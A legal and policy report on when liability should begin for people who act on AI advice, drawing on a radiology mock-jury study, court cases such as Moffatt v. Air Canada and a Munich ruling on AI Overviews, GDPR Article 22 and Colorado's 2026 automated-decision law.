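# Reliance as the trigger for responsibility when people act on AI advice

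## What relying on AI advice means, and when responsibility could begin

Doctors, recruiters, police officers and lawyers now see the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems when they make many decisions. People are sometimes hurt because a professional followed incorrect output or ignored correct output. Courts and lawmakers then have to decide who owed the injured person a duty and when that duty began. One possible rule is that responsibility begins with reliance, when a person lets the AI output shape their decision.

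In this report, advice means any AI output offered to a person who makes a decision, such as a score, ranking, flag, recommendation or draft. The decider is the person who makes or signs the decision after seeing the advice. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, such as a hospital, employer or police force, and the developer is the organisation that builds or supplies it.

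*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented lawsuit. In the case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but makes any bleeding worse, so they first order a CT scan of the brain. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist looks at the images, disagrees, and reports no bleeding. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

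In another version of the case, the AI system also misses the bleed, but the radiologist's report and the patient's injury are the same. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers that included both versions. Nearly three-quarters of the mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with half when the AI had missed it too and just over 56 percent when no AI was involved.

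A reliance rule also treats the two versions differently. In the original case, the radiologist saw the AI's advice and overrode it, so she did not rely on it. If she is at fault, it is under the ordinary duty to read a scan competently. Reliance could have triggered responsibility only in the version where the AI also missed the bleed.

### Six possible starting points

A trigger is the event that starts a legal or professional duty. In the case where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, at least six events could be the trigger.

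| Trigger | In the CT case | What a claimant or regulator has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer puts the system on the market | The system was defective, or the developer skipped a required safety step |
| Deployment | The hospital switches it on | The hospital chose an unsuitable system, or tested or supervised it badly |
| Output | The system returns "nothing abnormal" | The system produced this result for this patient, and the result was wrong |
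| Reliance | The radiologist lets that result shape the report | The result made a difference to the report |
| Signature | The radiologist signs the report | Who signed, and that the report fell below the professional standard |
| Harm | The patient suffers brain damage | The damage and what caused it, with no need to show fault |

Most of these have a counterpart in existing law. For release, it is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI from 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025). The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. England has no such rule for software sold on its own. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce,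 an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce considers that pure software probably does not count as "goods" under the current product liability statute.

The EU's AI Act puts some duties on deployers as well as developers because, according to a Council of the EU document on the Act, risk can come from how a deployer uses a system and not only from its design. Defamation law comes closest to basing responsibility on an AI's output rather than on someone's reliance on it. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that liability for defamation depends on whether a person "published" what the AI produced, and the claimant need not show that any reader acted on it.

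The familiar rule for lawyers is that they are responsible for what they sign. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a court brief that contained six AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist. A judge can hold the lawyers who signed such a brief responsible without working out how much they trusted the software.

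Under strict liability, causing harm is enough to make someone pay for the damage, even if they were not careless. The European Commission considered this for AI in its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which it has since withdrawn. In the text filed with the Council of the EU, the Commission deferred the question to a later review, partly on the ground that the products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely on sale.

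A duty can begin before a lawsuit does. Whatever triggers the duty, people can normally claim damages only once they have been injured. Botero Arcila explains in *AI Liability in Europe* that European law then typically requires proof of harm, fault and a causal link. The trigger determines whose conduct the court examines for fault, and from what moment. An early trigger helps a regulator more than a patient, because a regulator does not have to wait for an injury.

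### What counts as reliance

People rely on advice when they would or might have decided differently without it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this behavior from trust, which is how people feel about the system, and point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a radiologist at the end of a night shift may think poorly of the software and still use its result to settle a doubtful scan.

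Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The radiologist who overrode the correct flag is an example of under-reliance.

Three other things look like reliance in the records of a decision. The first is exposure, meaning that the advice appeared on the decision-maker's screen. The second is agreement, meaning that the final decision matches the advice, whether or not the advice caused it. The third is a formal statement that somebody "used" AI, such as a ticked box or a stock sentence at the end of a report. This statement doesn't prove reliance, because a hospital can add it to every report it issues, including those where the radiologist never opened the AI result.

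Suppose two radiologists, Dr Osei and Dr Lund, each receive the same scan, which shows a faint bright patch near the skull. Dr Osei reads the scan alone, decides the patch is an imaging flaw and types "no bleeding". She then opens the AI result, which also shows no bleeding. Dr Lund opens the AI result first. She notices the patch and considers calling a colleague, but types "no bleeding" instead because the AI found none. Their reports are identical, and their log entries also match if the hospital records only who opened the result. Both doctors agreed with the advice, but only Dr Lund relied on it to decide what to report.

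Whether a person relied on advice depends on what they would have done without it, not on what they would have done if given the opposite advice. Dr Osei might well have looked again if the system had flagged the patch, but that does not mean she relied on its silence, because she would have written the same report without the system.

The definition includes the word "might" because Dr Lund may not know whether she would have made that call. English courts face the same problem with causes in general. They usually ask whether the damage would have happened but for the defendant's act. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that courts may sometimes ask instead whether the act "materially contributed" to the damage.

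A hospital can make the two doctors easier to tell apart by having each radiologist record an opinion before seeing the AI result. Some evidence suggests that this matters to jurors. In the experiment with 282 participants, 106 of 142 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) when she had read it both before and after. But every participant read about a radiologist who overrode a correct flag, so the result doesn't show how jurors would treat Dr Osei, who agreed with a wrong one.

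Reliance is also narrower than causation. In fraud law, for example, a claimant normally has to have relied on the lie. Goldberg, Sebok and Zipursky, in *The Place of Reliance in Fraud*, discuss an American case in which an art dealer allegedly lied to a couple about who had painted a picture. The wife's mother paid the $15,000 bill as an anniversary present. If the dealer lied, the lie cost the mother money, but nobody had repeated it to her, so the court dismissed her fraud claim. In their account, relying on a statement means receiving it, believing it and acting on it.

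AI systems can do harm in the same indirect way. Software that sorts a hospital's queue of scans could put an urgent one last, and the patient could deteriorate before any radiologist had seen the scan or its ranking. The software would have caused the harm without any decision-maker relying on it, so a rule that assigns responsibility only when someone relies on the AI would not cover the case.

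### Whose duty, and to whom

Reliance can create two duties. The adviser owes the person who relied on the advice a duty to take reasonable care that it is accurate and that its limits are clear. In the CT case, the adviser is the developer, or perhaps the hospital that gave its staff the system. The person who makes the decision owes the person affected a duty to use the advice with proper care, as the radiologist does to the patient.

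An adviser can owe a duty to people other than the person who relied on the advice. In the Supreme Court of California's *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), a 13-year-old student alleged that a vice-principal had sexually assaulted her. Her school district had relied on glowing letters from his former employers when it hired him, and she alleged that those employers knew of earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. She had never seen the letters. The court held that the writer of a reference owes third persons a duty not to misrepresent the facts if doing so creates a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury to them. It drew on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a standard summary of American law. Under section 311, a person who negligently gives false information can be liable for physical harm to someone who reasonably relies on it, and to third persons whom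 the relying person's action could be expected to endanger.

The structure would be the same if a developer replaced the former employers, a radiologist replaced the school district and a patient replaced the student. A court might not accept the substitution, because the letters were statements by people who allegedly knew better. The court also limited the duty to cases of physical injury, so it would not protect a rejected job applicant.

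A person making a decision usually owes a duty to the person affected whether or not they use AI. A radiologist, for example, owes her patient competent care whatever tools she has. Relying on AI adds specific things to be careful about. According to Whittaker's summary, a professional in England may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, or for failing to test or validate its outputs effectively. The professional may also be negligent for *not* using AI where a competent colleague would have, and reliance can't trigger that liability because the professional didn't rely on AI.

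### Why start at reliance, and who holds the evidence

The main reason to pick reliance from the list is that advice generally harms nobody unless someone uses it. The queue of scans is an exception because the software acted without advising anyone. Advice can injure a patient only through someone's decision, and a duty that began before that decision would cover a great many outputs that had no effect.

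The decider also knows the context. She can see the patient's symptoms and earlier scans and can usually ask for a second opinion, while the developer may never learn that the patient existed. How much choice a person had matters too. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient subjected to AI without knowing it. If the duty starts at reliance, it falls on someone who had a choice about using the AI rather than on the unknowing patient.

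That argument depends on the decider really being in control, which Botero Arcila doubts. She writes that courts tend to blame the human at the end of an automated process, though that person may have had little power to prevent the harm. One reason they may lack that power is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking or to miss what the automation did not flag. A person affected by it can rely on a wrong result without choosing to.

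The more serious worry is that reliance is hard to prove. Whether the advice made a difference is a fact about the decider's reasoning, and she is the main witness to it and has an interest in the answer. If reliance starts her own duty, Dr Lund does better to claim that she made up her mind alone. If the patient sues the developer instead, it suits Dr Lund to say that the machine's advice misled her. The patient cannot easily contradict either claim.

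The Commission's 2022 proposal overlooked this. Its new rules on proof would not have applied where an AI system "only provided information or advice" and a human then acted. In the text filed with the Council of the EU, the drafters reasoned that the damage could be traced to the human, so causation would be no harder to establish than in a case without AI. That is right about a claim against the radiologist for a careless report, but it does not help a patient who wants to show that a wrong result from the developer's system led to the report. The drafters also acknowledged that the AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but gives injured people no right to see them.

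Reliance is even harder to prove when the advice is silence. In the case where both missed the bleed, the advice was the absence of a flag, and someone would have to prove reliance on that absence. The same difficulty arises in American fraud law when a seller keeps quiet about a defect. Goldberg and colleagues note that some courts presume reliance when the wrong is non-disclosure, while others think reliance is not as hard to prove as it seems.

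A decider who wants to avoid the duty can hide her reliance on AI advice or launder it. Hidden reliance is reliance that she does not disclose or that leaves no record, as when a doctor asks a chatbot on her own phone and writes up the answer. Laundered reliance is presented as if the decision rested on other grounds, such as a witness, a later review or the decider's own judgement. If Dr Lund relies on AI advice but writes "on my own review of the images, no bleeding", she has laundered her reliance. Laundering is probably harder to catch, because an auditor will find a reason already in the file.

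Neither requires a lie, because Dr Lund did look at the images and by the next morning may sincerely remember the conclusion as her own.

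## How courts treat reliance on advice and software

Long before AI systems gave advice, courts were deciding whether people had relied on what they were told. The legal claim that best fits wrong advice is negligent misrepresentation. The person suing must prove that they lost money by relying on false information that someone carelessly gave them. In other areas of law, reliance can be an excuse, and some claims over false or defective information do not require it.

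### Reliance as part of the claim

English law long gave little protection to people who lost money through careless words unless they had a contract or could prove fraud. The House of Lords changed that in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency was booking advertisements for a client and would have to pay for them itself if the client could not. It asked about the client's finances, and the client's bank, Heller, replied that the company was good for its ordinary business but marked the reply as given "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges accepted that a person who gives advice can owe a duty of care to someone they know will rely on it. The agency still lost the case because the bank had disclaimed responsibility.

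American courts often apply section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts to claims for financial loss. It covers people who supply information in the course of business to guide others in their transactions. The supplier is liable if the information is false, the supplier did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it, and the other person lost money by justifiably relying on it, which means relying on it with good enough reason. The section protects only a limited group, roughly the people the supplier meant to guide or knew the information would reach. A lender that bought a faulty AI credit score might have a claim for its losses on bad loans. A borrower the lender turned down would not, because the borrower never relied on the score.

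The best-known application to a chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for a refund within a week and was refused.

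The tribunal considered each element of the claim in turn. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot's information was misleading, as an Air Canada employee had admitted by email.

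The finding that Air Canada was careless was based on very little evidence. The airline gave none about how its chatbot worked or what it had done to keep the answers accurate. A developer with good testing records could contest a claim of carelessness much more effectively, since a system can give a wrong answer even when its developer took reasonable care.

On reliance, Air Canada argued that customers could find the correct rule by following a link. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. It accepted Moffatt's statement that they would not have taken a last-minute flight at full fare, and found this consistent with Moffatt's actions at the time.

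The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88, plus interest and fees. It aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt had said they would not have made the trip without it, but the tribunal still awarded the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement fare, treating the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights. That comes close to treating the chatbot's promise as true. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The ruling usefully illustrates the elements, but other courts do not have to follow it.

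### A claim that needed nobody's reliance

A German court rejected a similar argument about checking in a case that did not require proof of reliance. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. Above the links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that its AI system writes from web pages. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The system had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made the connection.

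On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements about the publisher and its subsidiary or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Earlier German case law had protected search engines from most liability for the pages they list. The court held that this protection did not cover the overview, because Google's system had composed a new statement and only Google controlled how the system worked.

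At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the overview against the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a false statement does not normally become acceptable just because a reader could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, since many people read a headline without opening the paper. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and check every link.

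In *Moffatt*, the argument about checking challenged reliance, since a person who should have checked the answer may not have been justified in relying on it. The Munich publishers did not have to show that anyone had relied on the overview. They proved that Google had displayed it by submitting emails with the overview attached and a printout of the results page. Munich Regional Court I interpreted the overview as an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand it, so it needed no evidence from an actual reader. The official German text, LG München I (2026), also makes clear that this kind of order does not require fault.

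Part of the reason is that the publishers wanted an order to stop the statements, not compensation. A publisher claiming damages in Germany would normally have to prove fault and a financial loss. If the loss was lost sales, it would need evidence that customers had believed the overview and gone elsewhere, so reliance would matter again as part of proving causation.

The law here is still changing. Google told The Decoder that the decision was "not yet final" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno) places it in a line of German rulings under different statutes. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had made up, and a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that there could be liability for AI overviews under competition law. In May 2026, a higher court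 in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Reliance as a defence

The law sometimes protects people because they relied on someone else. Company directors cannot check every figure they receive, and section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects them when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. When directors rely on an outside expert, they must reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

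Delaware's statutory protection for directors who rely on advice has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a twenty-minute oral presentation, without studying any documents. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they could not use the presentation as a defence, because the statute does not protect blind reliance. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways shareholders can defeat the defence, including by showing that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert.

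An AI system may not qualify as an expert under section 141(e), because the statute refers to a "person". Directors would probably have a stronger defence if an employee presented the AI output to the board in a report under the employee's own name. The defence could therefore encourage companies to have a human present AI advice, whether or not that human has examined it.

Taxpayers have tried a similar defence with software. In the United States, a taxpayer who carelessly underpays usually owes a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall, but can avoid it by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Relying on a human adviser can be enough. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court asked whether the adviser was competent, and whether the taxpayer had supplied accurate information and had actually relied on the adviser's judgement in good faith.

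In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court rejected a taxpayer's argument that his tax preparation program was to blame for errors in his return. The court said that such a program is only as good as the information its user enters, and that Bunney had not shown that the errors came from anything except his own negligence. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court cancelled the penalty of a taxpayer who had used an upgraded version of his usual program for an unfamiliar form and made a mistake while entering the figures. It accepted that this was an isolated mistake by someone who was trying to get his return right. *Olsen* is a small-case decision and sets no precedent.

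The outcomes differed because Olsen persuaded the court that he had made an honest effort and Bunney did not. The court did not treat the program in either case as an adviser whose judgement a taxpayer could adopt. That reasoning fits software that adds up whatever its user types in, but it fits an AI system less well, because a taxpayer could describe their situation accurately and still receive wrong advice about the law. A court would then have to decide whether trusting the advice was reasonable, a question it did not have to answer in *Bunney* or *Olsen*.

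These defences give people a reason to claim reliance, but a professional could also have a reason to deny it. Relying on an approved AI system might help show that she followed normal practice, but it might also make her responsible for checking the system's output.

### Clinicians who followed software

Court decisions about injuries from clinical software are rare. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries linked to AI or other software, both inside and outside health care. They sort the known medical cases into three groups. In the first, a defect in software that manages care or resources harms a patient. In the second, which is closest to AI advice, a clinician consulted software when deciding on care. In the third, the faulty software is inside a device, such as an infusion pump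 or surgical robot.

The overall pattern is unfavourable to patients. According to Mello and Guha, claimants struggle if they can show that software made an error but cannot identify the design defect behind it. A patient who sues a doctor has to show that following the software's output, or departing from it, was unreasonable. That is difficult when a system works well for some groups of patients and badly for others, because the doctor may have had no way to know that it was unreliable for the patient's group. Courts also appear to treat AI like any other software, so older software cases are likely to influence AI cases. The journal article behind their brief, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), calls the signals from case law "somewhat faint".

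*Skounakis v. Sotillo*, decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey in 2018, involved a doctor who used a computer program from a company called Dr. G's to treat Michelle Skounakis for weight loss. She had already been prescribed phendimetrazine, a weight-loss drug. When her weight loss stalled after almost six months, the doctor also prescribed Cytomel, a thyroid drug that carries a prominent warning against use for weight loss. She died of a blocked coronary artery within fifteen days.

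Her widower's medical expert blamed her death on the combination of drugs, and therefore on both the doctor who prescribed it and the company whose program recommended it. The trial court excluded his evidence, partly because he knew nothing about software. The appeal court reversed that decision because he was criticising the choice of drugs and did not need to understand the code. Because the doctor's prescriptions had followed the program, the court also allowed him to say that the company's negligence caused the death. It sent the case back for trial against both the doctor and the company.

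The appeal judges treated a match between the program and the prescription as enough to connect the two. They did not discuss whether the doctor would have chosen the same drugs without the program. In this report's terms, they inferred reliance from agreement alone. That may have been reasonable, since the drug combination was unusual and the doctor was using the program to run the treatment. The same inference would be wrong for Dr Osei, who agreed with the AI result without relying on it.

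The Fourth Circuit's decision in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022) depended on a time shown on a screen. In April 2016, surgeon Alexandria Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnea. At 4:34 p.m. she used Cerner's ordering software to request continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen, which she meant to begin immediately. She selected "daily" and "once" from the menus. Without her knowledge, "once" moved the start to 10 a.m. the next day, although her screen still showed 4:34 p.m. The hospital had set this default to suit its pharmacy.

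The correct time did appear on a later screen, but the oxygen order was the last of 30, and she could approve the whole list without scrolling to it. She found Taylor unresponsive at about 10:30 the next morning, and he was left with brain damage. Nobody disputed that continuous monitoring would have prevented the injury.

The trial judge dismissed the claim against Cerner because Taylor's side had not ruled out mistakes by the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital. The appeal court disagreed by two votes to one and sent the case back for trial. Under Virginia law an injury can have several causes, and Taylor's side had to show only that Cerner's negligence was one of them. Evidence supporting the claim included Booth's testimony that she had relied on the time displayed when she entered the order and had not noticed the later one. It also included a 2009 complaint in which a doctor elsewhere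 reported that Cerner's software had delayed a patient's medication until the next day.

The order in *Lowe* was for oxygen monitoring, although Mello and Guha describe the case as one about ordering medication. The difference matters to how the error happened, because a default designed for the pharmacy had altered an order unrelated to drugs.

The hardest evidence problem arose in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, went to a clinic that used HeartWise's screening program. Staff performed the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before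 Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, he asked the nurse practitioner whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and she said yes. He died less than three weeks later of a different congenital heart condition from his father's.

His widow sued the clinic, its doctors and HeartWise for negligence, and the clinic and HeartWise for fraud. The fraud claims depended on whether Sampson had relied on HeartWise's statements about its program when he chose the screening. Because he had died, the lawyers questioned his mother. She thought the family had looked at HeartWise's website together, but she did not know what her son had read there. She agreed that he would have gone on the recommendation of his sister, a nurse. She also said they had both read a large sign in the waiting room, and that he had agreed when she told him the tests were what they needed.

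The Alabama Supreme Court found substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on HeartWise's statements, and revived the fraud claim against the company. It rejected the fraud claim against the clinic because there was not enough evidence that he would have acted differently without the materials in the waiting room. The results probably differed because the family had looked at the website before making his appointment, while he saw the sign only after he had arrived for the tests. If he would have gone on his sister's recommendation anyway, it is hard to say that the website made the difference, but the court still left room for a jury to find reliance.

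In *Sampson*, the court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on a procedural ground, because nobody had properly put those claims before the trial judge. It did not decide whether a doctor is careless to trust a "normal" result. Mello and Guha report that the case could go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have examined the software's result more closely or reached the right decision on their own, but the ruling is weaker evidence about doctors' liability than this may suggest. HeartWise escaped the negligence claim, partly, according to Mello and Guha, because its licence left final decisions to the doctors. If other courts agree, a developer could use a contract term to place responsibility on the decider, even where the decider did little more than pass on the result.

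None of these cases involved a modern AI system, and newer decisions have not settled the matter. A 2026 outlook, HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, finds that "no clear framework has emerged" for claims against AI developers.

### When information counts as a product

A patient could avoid some of these problems if a court treated the information itself as a defective product and applied strict liability. American courts have done this with aeronautical charts.

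In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a private plane crashed into a ridge near Martinsburg, West Virginia, killing the pilot and his two passengers. Jeppesen's chart wrongly showed that the airport had a full instrument landing system, the radio equipment that guides a plane down to the runway. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska, killing its six crew. Jeppesen had drawn that chart from a faulty approach procedure published by the US government. Appeal courts upheld the claims against Jeppesen in both cases. They treated the charts as products because the company mass-produced them and sold them to pilots for direct use. In *Brocklesby*, Jeppesen was liable even though the mistake had started with the government. A developer whose system reproduced an error in its source data could also be held liable.

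The court that decided *Brocklesby* reached the opposite result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The court held that the book's contents were ideas and expression, not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass.

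The mushroom pickers relied on their book as heavily as the pilots relied on their charts, so reliance cannot explain the different results. The court worried that strict liability might lead authors and publishers to hold back useful ideas for fear of being sued. It saw a chart, by contrast, as a technical tool that presents data for immediate use. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

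AI advice falls on both sides of this line. A program that calculates a drug dose resembles the chart, while a chatbot's long answer about treatment options is more like the mushroom guide. A flag on a brain scan is probably closer to the chart, because it reports one technical finding for immediate use. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) notes that most American decisions had not treated computerised information as a product, and that *Lowe* leaves the question open. Mello and Guha mention a non-medical case in which a court dismissed design-defect claims, reasoning that algorithms are not products and that liability could restrict free speech.

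In a product liability claim, the claimant still has to prove that the information affected what the user did, but does not have to show that the user was justified in trusting it. For example, if a pilot never looked at a chart, an error on it did not cause the crash.

### What courts accept as proof

In four of these cases, a court had to connect someone's decision to software or to claims about it. In *Moffatt* and *Lowe*, the main evidence came from the person who had relied. *Sampson* depended largely on a relative's memory, and *Skounakis* on the match between the program and the prescription. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often courts depend on the decision-maker's own testimony, and Mello and Guha did not count how often this happened in their 51 decisions.

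Courts look for conduct that supports a claim of reliance. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, had phoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, and had applied for the refund well within the 90 days. These facts fitted the claim and would have been odd if Moffatt had never believed the chatbot. There was no similar evidence from the conduct of Dr Osei and Dr Lund, whose reports were identical.

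Moffatt and Booth also had reasons to say they had relied. Moffatt wanted a refund. Booth's account shifted blame from her to Cerner, as the dissenting judge in *Lowe* pointed out. He found it understandable that those responsible for Taylor's care would place blame "everywhere but on themselves". He thought Booth had missed a start time that the software displayed correctly. None of these courts had to decide whether to believe a decision-maker who denied relying on software.

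*Moffatt* suggests one way to handle missing evidence. Air Canada was in the best position to show what the bereavement fare would have been, but produced no evidence of it. The Civil Resolution Tribunal therefore assumed that any evidence the airline had would not have helped it, and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could draw the same inference against a hospital that refused to produce its log of when a radiologist opened the AI result. The inference is much weaker against a hospital that never kept a log, so a court that relied on it alone would give hospitals a reason not to keep one.

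## Statutes that apply once AI output influences a decision enough

Courts usually consider reliance after something has gone wrong. Several newer laws apply a similar test earlier, imposing duties on a company once an automated output has enough influence on a decision about a person. Some of these laws base the threshold on how much the output influenced the decision or whether a human took a real part in it, while others base it mainly on what the developer designed the system to do.

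### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The person is entitled to information about the logic involved and, as a minimum safeguard, can contest the result and have a human step in.

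A company could try to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities addressed this in their 2018 guidelines, which require human oversight to be more than a token gesture and to be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a less obvious way around Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to the applicant, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.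 It said it only supplied information and its partners made the decisions.

If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, it did not owe OQ an explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case that banks refused consumers with poor scores a loan in almost all cases.

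SCHUFA's duty therefore depends on how much another firm relies on its score. Suppose it sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everybody below a cut-off, while the other has a loan officer review the applicant's income and accounts, and often lends to people with poor scores. The score is a decision by SCHUFA in the first case and probably only information in the second, although SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it.

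The court's test concerns what lenders do, so a contract clause telling them not to rely on the score alone makes no difference if nearly every bank ignores it and the refusal rate stays the same. A credit agency can object that it should not answer for those banks, and the objection has some force because the agency doesn't control their loan officers. The banks hold the figures, however, so an applicant with one refusal letter cannot show what happens in "almost all cases". Until somebody obtains the data, the clause may be the best evidence available of how lenders use the score.

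Companies first judge for themselves whether Article 22 covers them. A data protection authority can then investigate, and a court can review the authority's decision in full. This can take years. OQ complained to the authority in the German state of Hesse in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado set a lower threshold. Its governor signed the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The Act replaces a 2024 law that never came into operation. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services.

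The duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* begin when a system's output "materially influences" a decision in one of these areas. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than trivial, and it must affect the outcome. The bill's list of ways an output can do so includes ranking, scoring and recommending, and ends with "otherwise meaningfully altering how" someone makes the decision. Those last words may extend the test beyond reliance. A ranking can change the order in which an employer reads applications without changing who gets the job, and a court could read the bill either way on whether that is enough.

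The Act excludes clerical and trivial uses, calculators, spell-checkers, and tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate, draft or organise material for human review. This exclusion sorts tools by what they produce, which is a poor guide to how much they affect a decision. If an AI summary of a CV leaves out the applicant's best qualification, she can lose the job just as she could with a low score, but the Act doesn't apply to a tool that only summarises.

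The Act also exempts consumer chatbots if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. It is unclear whether this exemption still applies when a recruiter quietly pastes CVs into one, because the recruiter arguably intends that use. Medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are also exempt, as are most health-care providers except when they make employment decisions. The radiologist in the CT case would therefore be outside the Act even though health care is on its list.

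Most of the duties fall on the deployer. It must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. The person can then have incorrect data corrected, though not a score or prediction, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The developer must give deployers documentation on the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

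The bill requires deployers to keep records for three years after each decision, but only those reasonably necessary to show compliance. Its examples are software version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks. These would show which system produced a score but not when the decision-maker saw it or what she thought beforehand, so a company could keep all of them and still be unable to say whether anybody relied on the output.

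Only the attorney general can enforce these duties and, until 2030, must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws, and the court would divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only if its system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it as intended. The bill also voids contract terms that make the developer or deployer cover liability for the other's part in such discrimination.

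### What counts as meaningful human review in Colorado

The person who conducts a "meaningful human review" must have the training to review the decision and the authority to approve, modify or override it. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, such as the application itself, and must not "default to the system output". She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors.

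That last requirement is the most important and the hardest to check. If a reviewer upholds 95 of 100 decisions, an investigator cannot tell from that figure alone whether she was deferring to the software or the software was right 95 times.

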